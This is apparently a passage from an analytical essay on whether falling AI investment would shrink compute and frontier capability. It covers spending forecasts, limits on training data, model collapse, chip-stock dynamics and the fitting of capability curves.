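In December 2026 the research group Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecast for neoclouds' capital expenditure between 2027 and 2030 from $1.27 trillion to $754.8 billion. A reporter for the Taiwanese outlet SunMedia, He Yingchen (2026), attributes the cut to problems with construction, permits and finance, including high interest rates on US government bonds and weaker credit markets. Bloomberg Intelligence cut its forecasts for large companies much less, by 11% for Microsoft and 2% for Amazon.

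These reasons concern the supply of money and buildings more than demand for AI, but they still support the premise because credit is part of the carrying capacity. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, also cited demand when it cut its forecast for 2030 spending on AI chips to $923 billion. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) lists slower growth in leading developers' new revenue, tighter finance and construction delays as reasons for the cut.

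Most of the forecasts that sounded like a reversal in autumn 2026 still describe growth:

| Forecast | What it covers | Expected spending |
|---|---|---|
| TrendForce, October | Nine cloud companies | Up 106% in 2026 and 60% in 2027 |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, December | Neoclouds and large cloud companies | Up about 40% in 2027 and 7–9% in 2028 |
| Stephanie Link, November | Data centres until 2030 | $3–4 trillion in total |
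| MacCarthy, October | AI data centres | Falls after a glut |

At Bloomberg Intelligence's growth rates, a company's spending of $100 in 2026 would rise to $140 in 2027 and about $151 in 2028, so growth would slow but spending would not fall. According to the Chinese financial site CFi, the chief economist of the investment company Apollo likewise said only that growth in AI spending may have peaked.

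Link, an investment manager at Hightower, had previously projected $7 trillion, according to Thoelcke. If her new figure of $3–4 trillion covers 2027 to 2030, it averages $750 billion to $1 trillion a year, close to the 2026 level. But if spending reaches $1.5 trillion in 2027, as TrendForce expects, only $1.5–2.5 trillion would be left for the next three years. Spending in those years would have to average $500–830 billion, at least 44% less than in 2027. Link made her forecast casually on television, and the two forecasts don't cover exactly the same spending. Still, a total that looks like a plateau can imply a contraction if the spending is concentrated early.

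None of these forecasts is very stable. Analysts' forecasts of 2027 spending by the 14 largest listed data centre developers rose 56% between August 2025 and February 2026, according to BloombergNEF's *AI data center build advances at full speed*. Bloomberg Intelligence's 40% cut for the neoclouds is a change of similar size in the other direction.

### Tests for a bubble in share prices

Economists have statistical tests for bubbles, which look at share prices rather than at spending. The price of an ordinary share changes unpredictably, so the best guess for next month is roughly this month's price. In a bubble, people pay more than a share is worth because they expect to sell it for even more, and the excess has to grow exponentially to keep them satisfied. The standard test fits this equation to many stretches of past prices:

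p(t) = μ + ρ × p(t − 1) + ε(t)

Here p is the price, usually as a logarithm, μ is a constant and ε is random error. If ρ is about 1, the price behaves normally. If ρ is clearly above 1 for a period, the price is growing explosively during that period.

Peter Phillips, Yangru Wu and Jun Yu applied such a test to the Nasdaq, an American share index with many technology companies, and found explosive growth from mid-1995 (*Explosive Behavior in the 1990s Nasdaq*, 2011). In *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* (2006), Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi concluded that the same boom was not necessarily a bubble. In their model, uncertainty about future profits makes a share more valuable. For example, a company whose profits will certainly grow 10% a year for 20 years ends up with 6.7 times its present profits. If growth is equally likely to be 5% or 15%, the average outcome is 9.5 times,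 because 15% growth multiplies profits by 16.4 and 5% growth by 2.7.

Their results differ because the first test measures how prices moved and the second examines what beliefs could justify them. The same problem arises with AI. Fan reports that share prices have fallen relative to the profits analysts expect, because those expectations rose, but that ratio is still high by historical standards. A test on prices alone could therefore find explosive growth where a test on prices relative to expected profits finds none. The reliability of the second result would depend on how accurate the analysts' expectations are.

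A positive result also doesn't show when prices will fall. The Nasdaq rose about fivefold between mid-1995 and its peak in March 2000, then lost almost all of that gain by October 2002. Prices can also fall sharply after a negative result. In Zeira's example of rational investors, the share always trades at about 33 times its dividend, so a test of that ratio would find no bubble, yet the price drops by 40% on the day growth ends.

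## Which of AI's inputs can be used up or damaged

Whether a fall in AI spending would become a collapse depends mainly on the third premise, that growth damages its own support. AI has many inputs, and heavy use affects them differently:

| Kind of input | What heavy use does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Not consumed by use | Nothing | Existing text, published methods, stored weights |
| Supplied at a limited rate | Causes shortages, but leaves later supply intact | Electricity, memory chips |
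| Erodible | Lowers later supply | Public tolerance of data centres, investors' trust, some sources of new text |

### Text that training does not use up

Text is the input people most often expect AI to run out of. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) compares the amount of text people have published online with the amount developers train on. The paper's 2024 revision estimates that the indexed web, the part that search engines cover, contains about 510 trillion tokens, although the figure could be from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Only 10–40% of this text is good enough for training, but developers can use the same text several times. A quarter of the indexed web, used three times, would be equivalent to about 380 trillion tokens.

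The largest training sets in 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens, and they were growing 2.4-fold a year. Four more years at that rate gives

10 trillion × 2.4⁴ ≈ 330 trillion tokens

This is why Villalobos and colleagues expected training sets to grow as large as the whole usable stock around 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032.

Training on all the available text would not use it up, whereas by the winter of 1964 the reindeer on St Matthew had eaten the lichen they depended on. A developer that trains on the entire web in 2028 can train on it again in 2029, along with whatever people have added in the meantime.

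What declines is the benefit of reading the same text again. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured this in 2023. If a developer has an amount U of text and repeats it R times after the first pass, their formula for the equivalent amount of fresh text is roughly

D = U × [1 + 15.4 × (1 − e^(−R/15.4))]

| Passes through the text | Worth this many times as much as one pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 |
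| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.6 |
| 40 | 15.2 |
| No limit | 16.4 |

*Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises the same result: four passes over the data barely reduce performance, more passes give useful gains up to about 16, and the gains end at about 40. The original experiments used at most 900 billion tokens, so the exact numbers may not hold for training sets many times larger.

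A fixed stock of text leads to diminishing returns. These could contribute to a fall in spending if investors had paid for faster progress than they got, but they would not make existing models less capable.

### Ways to train without more human text

The 2026–2032 range has begun, and developers have found other data to train on. In *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, Epoch AI agrees that leading training runs could use all public human text before 2030 but doesn't expect this to stop the runs from growing. Images, audio and video might increase the stock of public data tenfold or more, although it's unclear how much they would improve a model's most valuable abilities.

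Reinforcement learning needs even less human text. A developer gives a model problems whose answers a computer can check, such as programming tasks with automatic tests, and lets the model attempt each one many times. Training then strengthens the patterns that led to successful attempts. Epoch AI reports an estimate that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used tens of millions of tokens of human data to produce trillions of generated tokens for its R1 model, or very roughly 100,000 generated tokens for each human one.

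The method works best where checking is easy, and a model may rarely stumble on abilities far from what it has already learned. Epoch AI is uncertain how broad and lasting the benefits will be.

Developers can also have a model rewrite existing documents. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) describes experiments with more than a thousand small models in which the best mixtures contained about 30% rewritten text. Models trained on rewritten text alone did worse than those trained on natural text. In another experiment, the benefit of machine-written mathematics levelled off near 300 billion tokens.

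Better training methods also get more out of a fixed amount of text. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) does this with techniques that predate web-sized training sets, such as combining several models and discouraging each from memorising its examples. All of this makes text a weaker limit than it looked in 2022, but it also makes progress depend more on computing, which costs money every year.

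### The decline of Stack Overflow

The supply of new human text is easier to damage than the existing stock. Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions in public, has been an important source of training data. Cornelißen (2026), in *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, gives the number of new questions:

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014 (peak) | 207,169 |
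| November 2022 (launch of ChatGPT) | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The counts exclude deleted questions, so they change a little over time. The marketing news site PPC Land reported 1,442 questions for July 2026, while the later query that Cornelißen uses shows 1,175.

Before ChatGPT, the number of new questions on the site had already been falling by about 7% a year since its peak. At that rate, the site would still have received about 82,000 questions in September 2026.

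del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, tried to isolate the effect of ChatGPT. They compared Stack Overflow with Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users could not easily get ChatGPT, and with two mathematics sites, because ChatGPT was then bad at mathematics. Within six months, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen 25% relative to the others. The votes that posts received barely changed, so people had not merely stopped asking bad questions.

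Other sites may not have had this decline. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared 26 advice communities on the discussion site Reddit with 90 hobby communities over the same months and ruled out a decline of more than 3.4%. They also ran their method on 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and found false effects as large as those in published studies, because different kinds of communities were already following different trends.

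Such drift could explain part of the 25%, but hardly a 99% fall in less than four years. The two findings are compatible if people first switched to chatbots for the subjects chatbots handle best. Ibrahim and Zaki's main comparison also covers only the first six months after ChatGPT's launch, when fewer people used it.

### Whether later models suffer

The effect on training depends on which questions disappeared. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) classified Python programming questions by difficulty. In the three years after ChatGPT's launch, the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 53.8%, while the share of basic ones fell from about a third to 6.7%. Han and colleagues conclude that AI erodes easy knowledge first and that harder knowledge persists.

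If Python questions are typical of the site, the number of advanced questions fell by 86%, from about 16,400 a month in November 2022 to about 2,200 in December 2025, even though their share of all questions rose. Knowledge at Wharton describes an early study in which questions that combined topics in new ways increased by about 1,672 a month after ChatGPT appeared. By September 2026, the entire site was receiving fewer questions a month than that increase.

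Experts may be leaving online communities too. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports on a University of Auckland study that followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months. Contributors with the highest reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had found similar declines among novices and experts.

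None of these studies measured whether later models became worse. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) reproduces a reply in which a Stack Overflow executive pointed out that old answers remain available. Those answers don't help with newly released software, though, and Cornelißen considers it an open question whether documentation and code can fill the gap.

AI developers have substitutes for public programming sites. They can run a program to see whether it works, and their chatbots now receive many of the questions that programmers used to post there. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note, the chatbot companies own those conversations, so the decline of public sites probably hurts smaller rivals and open projects more than the leading developers. The most likely damage to models is weaker knowledge of new and unusual software. The sites could be slow to recover, because experts have little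 reason to visit a site where few people ask anything.

### Websites that block crawlers

Some publishers keep producing text but stop AI companies from collecting it. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined 14,000 websites that common training sets draw on. Within about a year, new restrictions had closed off roughly 5% of all the text in C4, a widely used training set, and 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources.

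These restrictions are usually requests in a file called robots.txt, which a crawler can ignore. They don't delete copies that developers already hold. Access can return as soon as the two sides agree on a price, as when OpenAI made a deal with Stack Overflow in 2024. Blocking therefore makes good new text more expensive, which favors developers who can pay for it, but it doesn't permanently reduce the supply.

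### Training on the output of other models

As models write more of the web, later models increasingly learn from text written by earlier ones, and rare knowledge can be lost along the way. Suppose one sentence in a thousand mentions a certain fact, and each new model learns only from 1,000 sentences written by the previous one. The chance that none of those sentences mentions the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the new model never learns the fact and cannot pass it on.

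In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it on Wikipedia articles and had it continue each short passage. They trained the next generation on these continuations instead of the articles, and repeated the process. Later generations got worse at predicting the real articles, favoured common phrasings and made mistakes the first model never would have made. Shumailov and colleagues call this model collapse. When they kept a random 10% of the original articles in each generation's training data, performance declined only slightly.

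Throwing away the original data is unusual. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained sequences of small language models on simple children's stories. Error rose when each generation's stories replaced the previous ones, but stayed level or fell when the new stories were added to the old ones.

They also proved a version of this for simple linear models. Let E be the first model's error. If output replaces data, every generation adds another E. If data accumulate, the newest output is only 1/n of the total in generation n, and it adds only E/n². The total is then

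E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which never exceeds 1.65E. Keeping only the latest output but producing more of it each time falls in between, because generation n adds E/n:

| What each generation trains on | Error after 10 generations | Error after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Latest output only | 10E | 100E |
| Latest output only, in growing amounts | 2.9E | 5.2E |
| Original data and all output so far | 1.5E | 1.6E |

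OpenAI's models wrote the "original" stories in the language experiment, so even the starting data was not human. The results were less reassuring for images of faces. Accumulating data slowed the decline but did not stop it, and the generated faces gradually lost details such as glasses.

Later papers still disagree about how serious model collapse is, partly because they define it differently. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers and argue that the worst predictions depend on unrealistic conditions. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation study. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines collapse as performing much worse than a model trained on the same amount of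 natural data.

By that last definition, a model could "collapse" while improving. A developer with no more natural text to add cannot use it in place of synthetic text, so it is more useful to compare the results with training on the existing text alone. Adding carefully made synthetic text often improves on that result.

Machine-written text is therefore unlikely to reduce general ability as long as developers keep their old data and filter the new. The risk is greater for languages with little text online. *Position* (2026), a paper about such languages, argues that generated text can easily overwhelm the small amount that people have written. Schaeffer and colleagues also take the loss of rare material seriously.

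### Electricity and memory chips

New power supply is slow to arrive, but using a lot of electricity this year does not reduce what a plant can produce next year. If AI companies cut back, power would become available at once, and the power lines and plants built during the boom would still be there. The limit on power would probably be higher after a contraction than before it. Epoch AI projects that AI data centres will use about 1.2% of the world's electricity in 2030, which suggests that local grid connections matter more than total supply.

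Making memory chips at full speed also does not stop a factory from making more later. The risk is that a later glut discourages manufacturers from building new factories. SK Hynix, a large South Korean memory maker, announced in late 2022 that it would cut its investment by more than half because demand had collapsed. It made a heavy loss in 2023 and a record profit in 2024. This looks more like oscillation than collapse, but cancelling a factory leaves a longer gap in supply because chip factories take so long to build.

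### Public tolerance of data centres

Public tolerance is one of the clearest examples of an AI input that can be used up. People who accept one data centre nearby may object to the fifth, especially if they blame data centres for noise or higher electricity bills. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition had blocked ($18 billion) or delayed ($46 billion) between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion in the following three months. The state moratorium proposals of 2026, and the 191 GW that Orennia considered at risk after the midterm elections, suggest that opposition has continued to grow.

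Part of this growth comes from there being more projects to oppose. A rise in the share of projects meeting resistance would be stronger evidence of erosion, but these totals don't measure that share.

Earlier pauses in approving data centres suggest that tolerance for them can recover within a few years. Amsterdam stopped approving new ones in 2019 and resumed about a year later under stricter rules. Singapore's pause lasted from 2019 to 2022. But both governments were worried mainly about land and power, and lasting public hostility may be harder to reverse. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American regulators did not approve construction of another reactor until 2012, although high costs had reduced orders even before the accident.

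A contraction in AI could either calm or worsen opposition to data centres. Fewer new sites would give people less to object to. But if a utility had built power lines for data centres that never opened, it might try to recover the cost from its other customers, who would then be more likely to oppose the next project.

Unlike the reindeer, companies can also build somewhere else. A moratorium usually applies to new sites, so it can stop the compute stock from growing without switching off the chips already in use.

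### Investors' trust

Investors' trust usually grows during a boom and erodes only when people lose money, so it can't cause an overshoot the way disappearing lichen can. But losing that trust can deepen the fall and delay the recovery.

The effect can last a long time. In *Depression Babies* (2011), Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel used surveys of American households from 1960 to 2007 to compare people who had lived through different stock market returns. Those who had experienced poor returns were less likely to own shares and put less of their money into them if they did. Recent returns had the most influence, but returns from decades earlier still had some.

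Households are only some of AI's investors, and professional lenders may return sooner if interest rates compensate them for the risk. Amazon or Alphabet could also start building again with profits from its other businesses as soon as its managers saw enough demand, whereas a neocloud or an unprofitable AI developer would have to persuade investors who had just lost money.

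## What falling investment would do to computing capacity and capability

While investors stay away, the chips they have already paid for can keep running, and developers keep the models they have already trained. The fourth premise, that capability falls when spending falls, therefore holds only if lower spending shrinks the supply of computing and less computing makes AI less capable.

### How far purchases must fall before the stock shrinks

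Let S be the compute stock, P the computing power of the chips bought per year, and δ the share of the stock that fails or retires per year. Then

dS/dt = P − δS

If purchases have grown at a steady rate r for several years, the stock ends up growing at the same rate. In that case dS/dt = rS, so P = (r + δ)S. The stock stops growing when purchases only replace retirements, at P = δS. To get there from the peak, purchases have to fall by the share

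1 − δ/(r + δ) = r/(r + δ)

Chip sales have grown about 2.5-fold a year, which is a continuous growth rate of r = ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92. If the stock of chips grows at the same rate and a fifth of it retires each year, then 0.92/(0.92 + 0.20), or 82%, of sales expand the stock, and the rest replace retired chips.

A smaller fall in purchases only slows the stock's growth. If purchases halve overnight and stay at that level, they run at 0.56S a year against retirements of 0.2S. The stock is then 32% larger after a year and keeps rising towards 2.8 times its size on the day of the cut.

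These percentages compare purchases with their rate at the peak. Yearly totals would show a milder fall, because purchases were still much lower at the start of the peak year. A 50% fall from the peak rate lowers the yearly total by only about 24%, and the 82% fall lowers it by 73%. Spending can fall further than purchases, because a dollar buys about 30% more computing power each year. A year after the peak, spending could be 86% below its peak rate before the stock started to shrink.

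Together, Link's and TrendForce's forecasts implied that spending after 2027 would average 44–67% less than in 2027. A fall that large would be a disaster for chip makers, but the world's computing capacity would probably still grow.

### Chip life and early shutdown

The result depends on how long chips last:

| Average chip life | Fall in purchases before the stock shrinks | Stock a year after purchases halve | Stock a year after purchases stop |
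|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 73% | +25% | −28% |
| 5 years | 82% | +32% | −18% |
| 8 years | 88% | +37% | −12% |

The equation assumes that new chips are as likely to be retired as old ones. Suppose instead that every chip lasted exactly five years. In a stock that had grown 2.5-fold a year, 61% of the chips would be less than a year old and under 2% would be in their final year. If purchases then stopped completely, the stock would lose only 15% in the first three years and the other 85% in the next two. Real chip lifetimes probably fall between these two cases, so a stock that had been growing fast is likely to shrink slowly at first and then quickly.

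Owners can also switch chips off before they fail. Suppose a chip rents for $2 an hour and costs 30 cents an hour in electricity and upkeep. Its owner is better off running it until the rent has fallen by 85%, whatever the chip originally cost. Rent stops covering running costs sooner for older chips.

Suppose purchases halve, rents collapse, and a year later owners switch off every chip more than two years old. Those chips would then provide about a fifth of total computing, so computing in use would still be 6% higher than before the cut. It would be lower only if purchases had fallen by more than 56%, compared with 82% if nobody switched anything off. Early shutdown therefore makes computing in use much more sensitive to a downturn than the compute stock, which still includes the idle chips. Owners can switch these back on if rents recover, unless they have sold them for scrap.

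The world total is also a poor guide to how much computing any single developer has. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI computing at the end of 2025. If the total fell by a fifth while OpenAI's share rose from 12% to 15%, OpenAI would have as much computing as before. A developer that ran out of money could also lose most of its computing while the world total was still growing.

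### A formula that links capability to computing

Relating computing capacity to frontier capability requires a measure of capability. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, uses the time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half of the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4, whose horizon is about four minutes.

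Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, derive a relation between this measure and computing. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the computing used to train a model, and E is the computing used for experiments. A is the quality of the algorithms. A × C is "effective" computing, because doubling the quality of the algorithms has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. The second equation comes from the economics of research. More experiments produce faster progress, and a positive β means that ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

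If experimental computing grows at a steady rate for long enough, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Time horizons and computing both grew at roughly steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, and in this model that requires F to be a power law, so that Y is proportional to (AC)^γ. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of a developer's research computing, the result is

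growth rate of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research computing

Everything before the last term is constant, so halving the growth rate of computing halves the growth rate of the time horizon. A horizon that used to double every seven months would then double every 14. When Whitfill and colleagues also account for human researchers, whose number at OpenAI has grown 1.6-fold a year, the horizon's growth rate falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

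Whitfill and colleagues tested the power law on two families of open-weight models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family were trained with nearly the same methods and differ mainly in how much computing their training used. On logarithmic scales, a single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after a correction for models that were too small for their training data. The relation held over about a 10,000-fold range of computing, though it flattened slightly at the top. Whitfill and colleagues call this evidence limited because it covers only two families and most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks.

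They then applied the formula to OpenAI's 2025 projection of its computing, which grows more slowly after about 2028. Models that complete one-month tasks half of the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For one-month tasks at 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen data is real, the delays get longer, and the delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

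Recent history fits the formula less well. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a forum post on METR's updated data, the time horizons of models from 2024 and 2025 doubled about every 3.5 months, twice as fast as before. Under the formula, the growth rate of computing should have doubled too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found a similar acceleration, beginning in April 2024, in another measure, and links it to reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. New methods can evidently change the pace of progress for a year or two, even if computing determines it over a decade.

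### Why the formula fails in a contraction

The formula isn't suited to negative growth in computing, because the model doesn't describe developers losing abilities they already have. If computing halved every year, the formula would nearly halve the time horizon every year as well, which would imply a steady loss of those abilities.

The mistake is in treating the long-run result as valid at all times. Let a be the growth rate of A, and g the growth rate of experimental computing. The second equation implies

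da/dt = a × (λg − βa)

When g is positive, a moves towards λg/β, the value at which the bracket is zero and the one Whitfill and colleagues use. When g is negative, the bracket is always negative, so a shrinks towards zero but never goes below it, which means algorithms keep improving, but more and more slowly.

An example with λ = β = 1 shows how much difference this makes. Suppose computing has been tripling every year, and algorithms have been improving threefold a year as a result. Computing then either halves once and stays there, or halves every year. The table sets both algorithms and the effective computing of the best model at 1 when the fall begins:

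| Years after the fall begins | Halves once: algorithms | Halves once: new model | Halves every year: algorithms | Halves every year: new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.55 | 0.77 | 1.79 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2.10 | 1.05 | 2.19 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 2.65 | 1.32 | 2.39 | 0.30 |

After three years of halving, algorithms would be at one eighth of their starting quality according to the long-run formula, but at 2.4 times their starting quality according to the underlying equation.

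A value below 1 means that a new model would be worse than the best existing one. The developer would keep using the old model, so frontier capability would not change. After a single halving, capability would stall for about 22 months and then rise again. If computing halved every year, capability would rise slightly in the first few months and then stop rising.

Developers could shorten the stall by training for longer or by cutting experiments instead of training. The C in the equation is the total number of operations, so half as many chips can match an earlier training run by running twice as long. In one of their checks, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training takes only a tenth of a developer's research computing. A developer with 100 units would then use 10 for training and 90 for experiments, and if it had only 50 units left, it could keep 10 for training by cutting experiments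 to 40.

The equation has no term for forgetting. It could therefore be too optimistic if research teams broke up and their knowledge went with them.

### Better methods or more chips

The stall would be shorter still if recent progress came mainly from methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one capability scale and placed 179 models on it. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, about the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. To separate methods from computing, they used Llama models trained in the same way at different sizes, where capability rose by about 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of training computing. After subtracting this effect from the frontier models, they had about 0.30 units a year left for better methods:

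e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The computing power needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of about six each year. If the computing power used for training had stayed constant, frontier capability would still have risen at a little over half its actual speed.

The estimate is very uncertain and depends heavily on the value 0.168, which comes from three Llama generations. Using only the second generation gives a fourfold yearly gain, while using only Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold gain. The overall range is from no gain to fiftyfold.

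Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes a stronger claim in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*: algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capability in recent years, although he considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. His colleague Sam McCandlish disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He added that outsiders generally overestimate how much computing Anthropic needs, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

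Part of the evidence concerns pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports figures that Kaplan gives for OpenAI's models, with scores on Anthropic's version of a capability index based on many benchmarks:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
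| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models predict text about equally well, so the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 must come from what OpenAI did after pre-training. GPT-4.5 had the best pre-training but scored below o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal loss, but their scores rise from 130 to 133 to 140.

The reinforcement learning behind these gains also uses computing, but Anthropic clarified that the figure of 10²⁶ includes it, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply to that post points out that the figure covers only "most" Claude models, so Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest, may have used more. Todd had already suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos might owe its lead to an unusually large increase in training computing that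 Anthropic could not repeat. Good methods may be enough to bring a model close to the frontier, but setting a new record still requires a larger training run.

### How much computing research needs

Ho and colleagues' calculation freezes training computing but lets algorithms improve as before. In a real contraction, experiments would lose computing too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes the dependence simply: researchers without computing can't find out which of their ideas work, and computing without researchers has nothing worth running. He uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

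rate of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing)^0.45

It gives these results, where 100% is the rate before the contraction:

| Research computing | Research labour | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Halves | Unchanged | 73% |
| Falls by 80% | Unchanged | 48% |
| Halves | Halves | 50% |
| Halves | Doubles | 107% |

The exponents are rough guesses. Whitfill and colleagues cite an estimate for OpenAI in which computing has a weight of only a third. With that weight in this formula, halving computing would reduce progress by about a fifth.

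The last row matters because AI systems now do part of the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing goals. If such systems improved enough to double useful research labour, they could make up for losing half the computing. But they run on the same scarce chips. If all research labour were AI and its quantity rose and fell with computing, halving the computing would halve progress.

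According to Tadepalli, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would also have increased its research computing to make use of its more productive researchers, and that AI's own share is below half once this is counted. Outsiders can't easily settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

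Smaller training runs could also make existing methods less effective. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help only at large scale. In his invented example, an architecture called mixture of experts barely improves the efficiency of a run of 10²⁰ operations but makes a run of 10²⁵ four times as efficient. A developer that had to train at a hundredth of its former scale might therefore lose more than a factor of 100 in effective computing. If the scale only halved, the extra loss would probably be small.

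This evidence suggests that a deep cut in computing would slow algorithmic progress substantially, perhaps by half, without stopping it. The fourth premise is therefore weak for frontier capability. Falling investment could well cause a plateau of a year or more, but capability would decline only if developers lost weights or knowledge they already have.

### An S-curve that turned in June 2025

A plateau might also arrive while investment is still growing. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) looked for early signs of one by fitting an S-curve to METR's time-horizon figures for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. The fitted curve's turning point, after which growth stops speeding up, was 6 June 2025.

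The turning point of an S-curve is at half its ceiling, so this fit implied that time horizons could at most double from their June 2025 level. The curve matched the data closely, with a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential trend.

But Ge and colleagues had chosen the S-curve to minimise this error, whereas METR had fitted its trend to the logarithm of the horizon. When error is measured in minutes, a 10% error on a two-hour horizon counts for far more than a 50% error on a four-minute one. A few models from late 2024 and 2025 therefore largely determined where the curve bent. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, and say they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts are rather than make their own forecast.

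Later models soon passed the ceiling. The last model in the fit had a horizon of just under three hours, so the ceiling was below about six hours. METR estimated a horizon of roughly 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Anthropic reports a horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview, which is near the upper end of what METR's tasks can measure. Nguyen and Fithian note that horizons were still growing exponentially when METR's chart ended in May 2026.

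Ge and colleagues proposed a second model, in which capability is the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for reasoning. When one technology levels off, the next can keep total growth looking exponential for a while. They put the turning point for base models in November 2024 and the one for reasoning in June 2026. This model stays close to METR's trend until July 2026 and then flattens, unless another breakthrough arrives.

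The first of those dates looked right for more than a year. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI's pre-training hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. But *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI measured the loss on a small set of text from its own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that this way of measuring it explains the shape of the curve. If the acceleration is real, a technology that seemed to have passed its turning point began improving quickly again.

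The turning point for reasoning is harder to check, because METR's chart stopped just before it. *My picture of the present in AI*, a forum essay, describes METR's test as mostly saturated for tasks at 50% reliability. The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no plateau so far. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, two months after the predicted flattening.

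Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* compared how well different curves predict data not used to fit them, which is a better test than closeness of fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures.

The choice of units affects all such curves. Nguyen and Fithian found that two-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Increasing the time horizon from three to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the fast growth in 2023 and 2024 probably reflects how little difficulty rises between two and 30 minutes.

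### Why early data can't reveal an overshoot

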